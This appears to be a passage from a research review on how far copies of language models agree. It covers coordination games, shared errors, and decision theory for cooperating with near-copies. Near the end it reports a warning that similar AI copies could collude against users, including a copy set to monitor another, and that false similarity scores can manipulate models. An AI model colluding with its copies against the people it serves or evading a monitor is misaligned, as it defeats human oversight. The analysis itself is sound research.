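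On the Nottingham questions, people often matched by choosing the culturally familiar option, while models relied more on an option's position or on how central it was. When asked to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, models matched at least as often as people. More reasoning didn't help. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer, it often chose the first option in a randomly shuffled list, which makes two copies disagree if they see the list in different orders.

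These results don't necessarily conflict with the high matching rates that Ballestero and colleagues found. A model can answer an open question with the most obvious choice, such as the number 1, but a fixed list of options may not include an obvious choice.

### How reasoning, tools and roles change agreement

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) measured agreement in a game that punishes predictable players. Two players, Row and Column, each choose between two actions. Row does better when the actions match, and Column when they differ. One of Row's prizes is 2, 4 or 8 times the base amount. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, Row chooses each action half the time whatever the size of that prize. Two copies playing Row should therefore agree 50% of the time.

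Foster found that when models reasoned before answering, Row copies agreed at least 83% of the time in every game, except for Gemini when the large prize was four times the base amount. The table gives averages with and without a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1.

| Model | Prize × 4, no tool | Prize × 4, with tool | Prize × 8, no tool | Prize × 8, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
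| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 55% | 99% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 93% | 99% | 98% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 95% | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 48% | 90% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 53% | 95% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 51% | 98% | 66% |

Without the tool, the models nearly always chose the large prize. Some worked out the correct mix of actions but picked a single action anyway. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, and continued, "But since I have to pick one." Reasoning often made copies more likely to agree. With the prize at four times the base amount, agreement between Qwen copies rose from 60% when they answered immediately to 99% when they reasoned.

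The tool helped only when models used it. Gemma requested a random number in 7% of its decisions at the two larger prizes, so its copies still agreed almost every time.

Foster kept the prompt the same within each pair and sampled at a temperature of 1 or the provider's default, so the disagreement comes from sampling and an unknown amount of numerical noise. Changing the role or the prompt had large effects. At the fourfold prize, Luna's copies agreed 96% of the time as Row but only 57% as Column. When the prizes favoured neither action, Gemma as Row chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, so two copies would always agree if given the same prompt but never if their prompts listed the actions in opposite orders.

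Realistic scenarios also produce fairly stable choices. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed models in dilemmas such as whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same decision. They ran 13 models five times each on 278 scenarios at a temperature of 1. On average, 92% of the runs matched the most common result for their scenario.

That figure is higher than the rate at which two runs agree. If four runs out of five have the same result, 80% match the majority, but only six of the ten pairs match each other. If each run is classed only by whether it reached the best joint outcome, a 92% majority rate means that two runs agreed about 85% of the time. Each model's overall score varied by only 1.6 points between runs, so this score was much steadier than the individual results.

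### When copies need to choose differently

In an example from *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), two identical robots start midway between two charging bays. Both can recharge only if one goes left and the other goes right. If they follow the same deterministic rule and see the same situation, they go to the same bay. Changing the rule helps only if the new one gives the robots some way to act differently.

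Language models have the same difficulty. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes identical agents in the cooking game Overcooked that all went to the same station, leaving none to prepare the ingredients it needed.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that the other player was running the same model. They scored each pair's joint payoff from −1 for the worst possible to +1 for the best, with 0 for an equilibrium without coordination. Identical reasoning helped when the game rewarded choosing the same action. Several open-weight models scored above zero in those games but below −0.5 when the game rewarded choosing different actions. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better.

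It is unclear how copies of the commercial models came to choose different actions. The study ran the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and a copy that knew its number could have used it to choose differently, but Sinishaw and colleagues say the copies had no such number. The experiment also used a temperature of 0.7, independent seeds and rotated action labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of numerical noise.

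In one of the games that Cobben and colleagues tested, both players want to match but each prefers a different option. Two copies of a model often both insist on their own preference and so fail to match. Pairs of different models did about 6 points better on average, but about 8 points worse in games that simply reward matching.

Giving copies of a model different roles doesn't guarantee that their choices will work together. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), a GPT agent adopted an arbitrary convention in one role and considered the opposite convention natural in the other. Each choice seemed reasonable on its own, but the two together would have failed.

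Copies of a model differ more reliably when each picks an answer independently at random than when each only tries to differ. Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Two copies gave the same answer 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the models were only trying to differ.

### The same mistake in many conversations

A person's error of judgement usually affects one case, but a model can make the same error wherever the same situation comes up. *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations", and gives this as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement.

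Suppose 10,000 users describe the same situation, and a model handles 1% of situations badly. If copies make mistakes independently, about 100 users will get a bad answer. If copies always agree, there is a 99% chance that no users get a bad answer and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is 100 in both cases, but when copies always agree, the worst case is 100 times that average.

A high agreement rate doesn't prove that copies fail on the same cases. Two copies that each make independent errors 1% of the time agree in about 98% of cases, mostly because both are right. Agreement is evidence of shared errors only when it exceeds what independent errors would produce. In the repeated runs by Cobben and colleagues, GPT-5.1 missed the best joint outcome 27% of the time. If those failures had been independent, two runs would have had different results in about 40% of scenarios. The majority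 rate for GPT-5.1 implies that they differed in only 13 to 18%. Its failures therefore recurred on many of the same scenarios, and a second attempt would often have failed too.

An opponent can also learn more from copies that are predictable. Foster chose the best response to half of a model's replies, then tested it against the other half. Without the random-number tool, the opponent earned 16 to 56% more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. With the tool, the gain was 4 to 14% against four models and not clearly above zero against Haiku and Luna. Since the replies came from separate requests, an opponent can use what it learns from one copy against the others.

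Agents that make the same choice can also overload a shared resource, even when each choice would be sensible on its own. Suppose 100 agents each have a 50% chance of using a service that can handle 60. If they decide independently, the service is overloaded about 2% of the time. If they all make the same choice, it is overloaded half the time. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) therefore describes unpredictability as a safety mechanism. Agents that reason deterministically and in similar ways can overload the resource together, but randomizing independently makes this much less likely, even if they all use the same probability.

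One advantage of consistent errors is that testers can reproduce them. A single test of the right situation can reveal a mistake that every copy makes, and correcting the model then removes it from all of them.

### From one choice to a long task

Most of these agreement rates describe a single short choice. If two copies agree on 95% of decisions, and the decisions are independent, they agree on 20 decisions in a row only 36% of the time. At a 99% agreement rate, they agree on 100 decisions in a row 37% of the time.

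Even this calculation assumes that the copies keep facing the same situation. Once they choose differently, their histories differ, so an agreement rate measured on identical prompts no longer applies. The software-repair agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied often diverged early in a task.

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) makes a similar distinction when comparing different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini each made the same choice as a Gemini model in 94 to 95% of 240 single decisions. According to the paper, this doesn't establish "full behavioral equivalence", which would require rerunning whole simulations with each model.

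Copies of a model can keep disagreeing when each copy sees its own earlier choices. Foster asked models to choose between two options with equal probability ten times in a row and showed them their earlier choices each time. Five of the six models switched options in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. Two copies that alternate perfectly but start with different options will disagree at every step. Yet all 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each option, so its copies always agreed on the totals.

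Copies can take different steps through a long task and still reach the same result. For example, copies running in two number formats wrote different programs that nearly always passed or failed the same tests. For an agent, the most informative measurement compares the copies' final actions, such as deleting a file or reporting a problem, over many complete runs of the task.

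## When near-copies can rely on each other to cooperate

Two copies that tend to choose alike may have a reason to cooperate that strangers lack. The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether playing against a copy changes the right choice, and the question is harder when the players are only near-copies.

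### The dilemma against a copy

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, uses these payoffs, in dollars:

| First player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns $2 more if the other player cooperates and $1 more if the other player defects. Hofstadter argues that good reasoners should still cooperate with each other. If logic determines the right choice, that choice is the same for all of them, so they will all cooperate or all defect, and they all prefer the first outcome. He calls players superrational if they reason this way and rely on each other to do the same.

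Hofstadter argues that two players' choices can match without either affecting the other, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. This is his reply to the many people to whom the idea sounds like magic.

He tried the game on twenty friends, each choosing one move to play against all the others. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Two friends picked at random would have made the same choice only 56% of the time, so they were far from being copies.

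Copies can also act differently because they choose at random. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, notes that two agents with the same decision procedure may both decide to flip a coin and get different results. Hofstadter calculates that if both copies cooperate with probability p, each earns 1 + 3p − p² on average, which is highest when p is 1. Exact copies that can choose p therefore do best by always cooperating.

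*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) considers imperfect replicas. Each of two players may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other doesn't take theirs. A player who treats their own choice as evidence of the other's should decline the $1,000 if the average chance that the two choices match exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. Here that threshold is 50.05%, so even a very poor replica would be accurate enough. Lewis himself would take the $1,000 however alike the players were.

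### What three theories recommend

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. If the copies can't affect each other, a causal reasoner defects against an exact copy just as it would against a stranger, so two such copies earn 1 each.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect after learning that one had chosen it. Suppose the other player matches one's choice with probability q, whichever choice that is. The expected payoffs are

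cooperate: 3q

defect: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Suppose a model and its near-copy each choose to cooperate or defect, and whichever the model chooses, the near-copy chooses the same with probability q. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Cooperating is better with an exact copy, because the choices always match and the model earns 3 rather than 1. With a near-copy, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5 − 4q, so cooperating is better when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At q = 80%, cooperating earns 2.4 and defecting earns 1.8, but at 60%, cooperating earns 1.8 and defecting earns 2.6.

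An agreement rate measured from outside can't simply replace q. Suppose two players each cooperate 90% of the time, independently, and both know this. They agree 82% of the time, which is above 5/7. But the other player cooperates 90% of the time whatever the first player does, so cooperating earns 2.7 on average and defecting earns 4.6. For cooperating to earn more, a player's own choice has to be evidence about the other's, for example because the player doesn't yet know which choice their shared reasoning will lead to.

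Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) introduced functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. An agent using the theory asks which output would have the best results, given that everything else computing the same function would produce that output too. Such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

Functional and evidential reasoners choose differently when a correlation has some other source. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential reasoner avoids smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion, but a functional reasoner smokes because the lesion isn't computing anyone's decision.

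Yudkowsky and Soares compare imperfect copies to two calculators working on the same sum. One can be fairly sure that both will show the same answer, though a cosmic ray might have struck one of them. That possibility weakens the link between their answers but does not remove it.

The theory lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if a function gave an output that it logically cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the theory's main drawback compared with causal theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which restates the theory in causal diagrams, also concludes that it would need something like a formal theory of logical causality. Without one, it is unclear how to treat a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model because, strictly speaking, the two compute different functions, even if they nearly always give the same answer.

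| Theory | Exact copy | Similar copy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Defect | Defect |
| Evidential | Cooperate | Cooperate if q exceeds 5/7 |
| Functional | Cooperate | Cooperate if enough of the similarity comes from shared computation |

### The causal theorist's objection

A causal decision theorist can accept every claim about how alike the copies are and still defect. Lewis says he would defect even if he were certain that both players would decide alike. He reasons that his choice doesn't affect the other player's, and that he earns more by defecting whatever the other player does.

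One reply is that causal reasoners end up poorer, since they earn 1 against their own copies while evidential and functional reasoners earn 3. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers the same charge in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already put $1,000,000 in a box or left it empty, based on a forecast of the player's choice. He argues that the player has no choice about whether the million is there. Similarly, a causal reasoner whose copy defects could have earned only 1 or 0, and got the 1 by defecting.

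Yudkowsky and Soares object that this answer relies on imagining one player choosing differently while the other's choice stays fixed, which can't happen if both run the same function on the same input. The causal theorist can respond that the comparison is only meant to isolate what this particular act would cause, not to describe something that might happen.

Leslie (1991) argues that a person can get things done without causing them in the strict sense. If an exact double in another part of the universe must throw a stone whenever he does, then he can have a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as true causation for this purpose. The argument is strong for an exact double, which can't fail to match, but a near-copy has only some probability of matching.

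In a further reply, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal reasoner would gladly commit to taking only one box before the predictor makes its forecast. Likewise, an agent about to be copied would want to become a cooperator first, since that would cause its copy to cooperate too. They argue that a theory can't be the right standard of rationality if following it leads an agent to abandon it. Some causal theorists accept the inconsistency and maintain that each choice is rational when the agent makes it.

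These replies show that causal reasoners do worse against their copies and would choose a different policy beforehand, but they don't refute Lewis, who can accept both points. The disagreement matters less in practice for deployed models, because a developer who trains a model to cooperate with its copies causes all of them to cooperate. A causal reasoner could therefore endorse the training, but a deployed copy that reasoned causally about a single game would still defect.

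### A scale between strangers and exact copies

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for players who are only partly alike. Both players start with the same strategy s, and one considers switching to s′. That player believes that the other will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep to s. The pair is in a b-similarity equilibrium if, for every possible s′,

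payoff(s against s) ≥ payoff(s′ against a player who uses s′ with probability b and s otherwise)

When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for both.

With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, suppose that both players cooperate and one considers defecting outright. The switch would earn 1 if the other player joined in and 5 if not, so

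b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b

Continuing to cooperate earns 3, so mutual cooperation is stable against this switch if b is at least 1/2. Now suppose both defect and one considers cooperating outright. Switching earns 3b and continuing to defect earns 1, so mutual defection is stable against this switch if b is at most 1/3.

These thresholds differ from 5/7 because q is the probability that the other player matches either choice, while b applies only if one switches, and a match is otherwise certain. Starting from mutual cooperation with b = 1/2, the other player matches cooperation 100% of the time and defection 50% of the time, an average of 3/4. Starting from mutual defection with b = 1/3, it matches defection 100% of the time and cooperation a third of the time, an average of 2/3. The 5/7 threshold lies between these averages.

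The full definition is stricter, because s′ can also be a random mixture. A player can switch from always cooperating to defecting 1% of the time, and such small switches are more tempting than complete ones:

| Starting point | No complete switch pays if | No switch of any size pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | b ≥ 1/2 | b ≥ 2/3 |
| Both defect | b ≤ 1/3 | b ≤ 1/4 |

If a cooperator starts to defect occasionally, each defection raises its payoff by 2. If the other player does the same, its defections mostly occur while the first player is cooperating, and each of those lowers the first player's payoff by 3. Occasional defection is therefore worthwhile if 2 > 3b. If the first player switches completely to defection, the other player's defection lowers the first player's payoff from 5 to 1, a loss of 4, so a complete switch is worthwhile only if 2 > 4b. For b between 1/4 and 2/3,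 each player cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b) in equilibrium, which is two-thirds when b = 1/2.

A functional reasoner could use the same calculations by treating b as the chance that the other player's choice comes from the same computation, but Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal reasoner could not use them. They offer the concept mainly as a description of how language models reason and leave open whether ideal agents should reason this way.

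They also prove a limit on how much players can lose by being less than identical. Let R be the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In any b-similarity equilibrium with n players,

equilibrium payoff ≥ payoff if everyone used s′ − R × (1 − b^(n−1))

for every alternative strategy s′. The proof considers one player switching to s′. All the others join in with probability b^(n−1), and if any of them don't, the player loses at most R compared with everyone using s′. Since the switch can't be profitable in equilibrium, the bound follows.

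In this two-player game, R is 5, so at b = 0.99 each player is guaranteed at least 2.95, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. The actual loss is zero, because full cooperation is the only equilibrium above b = 2/3. With 100 players and the same b, the possible loss rises to 63% of R. The theorem applies only where an equilibrium exists, and some games have none for intermediate values of b.

### Programs that recognize each other

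Players can also cooperate without evidential reasoning if each one's program affects what the other does. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. This is an ordinary game, so a causal reasoner can accept its equilibria.

The simplest method requires an exact match. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a program called CliqueBot that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. But if two versions differ even by an extra comment in the code, they defect against each other, even though they follow the same policy.

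Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that responds to what the other program does, however its code is written:

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately.
2. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it.
3. It then does whatever the other program did in the simulation.

When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates immediately, and every program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If ε is 1%, a program that always defects earns only 1.04 on average, because the other side nearly always defects in return.

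With three or more players, each simulation starts almost two new ones, and the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which lets them coordinate how deep the simulations go. In another approach, a program cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, but such proofs may be impossible for a large neural network.

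*Similarity-based cooperation* needs much less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each policy receives only a noisy measure of how different the two policies are, and it cooperates if that number is below its threshold. In one example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus uniform random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. A player who lowers their threshold to 0.9 will defect 20% of the time, but the larger gap makes the other player defect 10% of the time. The first player gains 0.2 on average from their own defections and loses 0.3 from the other player's, so lowering the threshold leaves them worse off on average.

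Small accidental differences reduce cooperation only slightly here. If one threshold is 1 and the other 0.99, the players still cooperate 99% and 98% of the time, whereas two slightly different CliqueBots would never cooperate. But cooperation also depends on how much a lone defector receives. If that payoff is 5, the same signal supports cooperation at most two-thirds of the time.

The paper proves that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves. Finding such outcomes by training is harder. Randomly initialized policies that learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting, but policies that had first learned to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

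### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models cooperate more when told that the other player is similar to them. Nine models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, and were instructed to maximize their own points. The prompt described the other agent's decision-making as X% similar to the model's own, with X ranging from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times at each similarity level.

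Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the similarity score, the results varied by model:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%.
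- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers. Its cooperation then fell to zero as similarity rose further.
- GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every level and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

With these payoffs, the threshold is 1/2 for b and 3/4 for q. The models' written reasoning contains both calculations, which may be why they switched at different levels. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 lowers the threshold for b to 1/5, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did start cooperating at much lower scores.

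Haiku's reasoning suggests why its cooperation fell. In one answer at 80% similarity, it calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated. In another at 100%, it reasoned that an identical player would also see that defecting is always better, so both would defect. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way. High similarity can therefore make a causal reasoner more confident that its copy will defect.

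Cooperation also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt described the same scores as percentages of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Haiku never cooperated. In a three-player game, where the predicted threshold is still b = 1/2, only Gemini cooperated at high rates.

Some models responded to scores that meant nothing. In one test, models were told that the score compared two random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls assigned to the players by an outside process. Gemini and Haiku cooperated much as they did with other scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognized that the score was irrelevant, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

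This makes a similarity score easy to abuse, because a false one could lead a model to cooperate with an opponent that will defect. After reading another model's answers and explanations for a set of very hard academic questions, the models also rated it as much more similar to themselves than the agreement between their answers justified.

### When small differences matter

Numerical differences rarely change a single choice when the model clearly favors one option. Kadadekar estimated that batching changed about 0.16% of refusal decisions. If copies differed that rarely in a Prisoner's Dilemma, their probability of matching, q, would be 99.84%, far above the 5/7 threshold. Even if 10% of choices differed, an evidential reasoner would expect a payoff of 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

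Kundu and colleagues warn, however, that similar agents might also collude against users or third parties. An operator who uses one copy to monitor another can't count on rounding noise to keep the two from cooperating.

If a model is almost evenly split between cooperating and defecting, rounding can make one copy cooperate and the other defect, which leaves the cooperator with nothing. The same can happen when the estimated similarity is close to the threshold. At exactly 50% similarity, Kimi K2.6 calculated in two answers that cooperating and defecting had the same expected payoff, but it cooperated in one answer and defected in the other.

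Small mismatch rates add up over long tasks if a joint plan works only when every step matches. The chance of a complete match falls below 5/7 after about 340 steps at 99.9% agreement per step, and after 34 steps at 99%.

*Many players.* Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends largely on whether one defector can spoil the outcome for everyone. In a game that Hofstadter calls Wolf's Dilemma, each of twenty people can press a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is worthwhile only if each of the other 19 is at least 88.6% likely to refrain, assuming they act independently. If each copy had a 0.16% chance of pressing by accident, refraining would stop being worthwhile with more than about 1,440 other copies.

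Other large groups can tolerate more differences. In the public goods game that Kundu and colleagues analyse, players contribute to a common pool that grows by half before everyone shares it equally. One defector reduces the pool but doesn't empty it, so the value of b needed for full contribution is 1/3 with two players, 1/2 with three, and never more than 2/3 however many join.

A scheme that requires replicas to be exactly identical may fail over harmless differences, depending on what it compares. Replicas that load the same weight file would pass a comparison of their weights, while a quantized copy would fail it even if it made all the same choices. Two healthy replicas could fail a bit-for-bit comparison of their logits because their batch sizes differ.

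Simulation avoids this problem but can accumulate errors. Suppose each simulation in Oesterheld's program has a 0.1% chance of turning cooperation into defection. With ε at 1%, a chain averages 99 simulations, and about 9% of chains contain such an error. Raising ε to 10% shortens the average chain to nine simulations and reduces that share to about 0.9%, but it lets a program that always defects earn 1.4 instead of 1.04.
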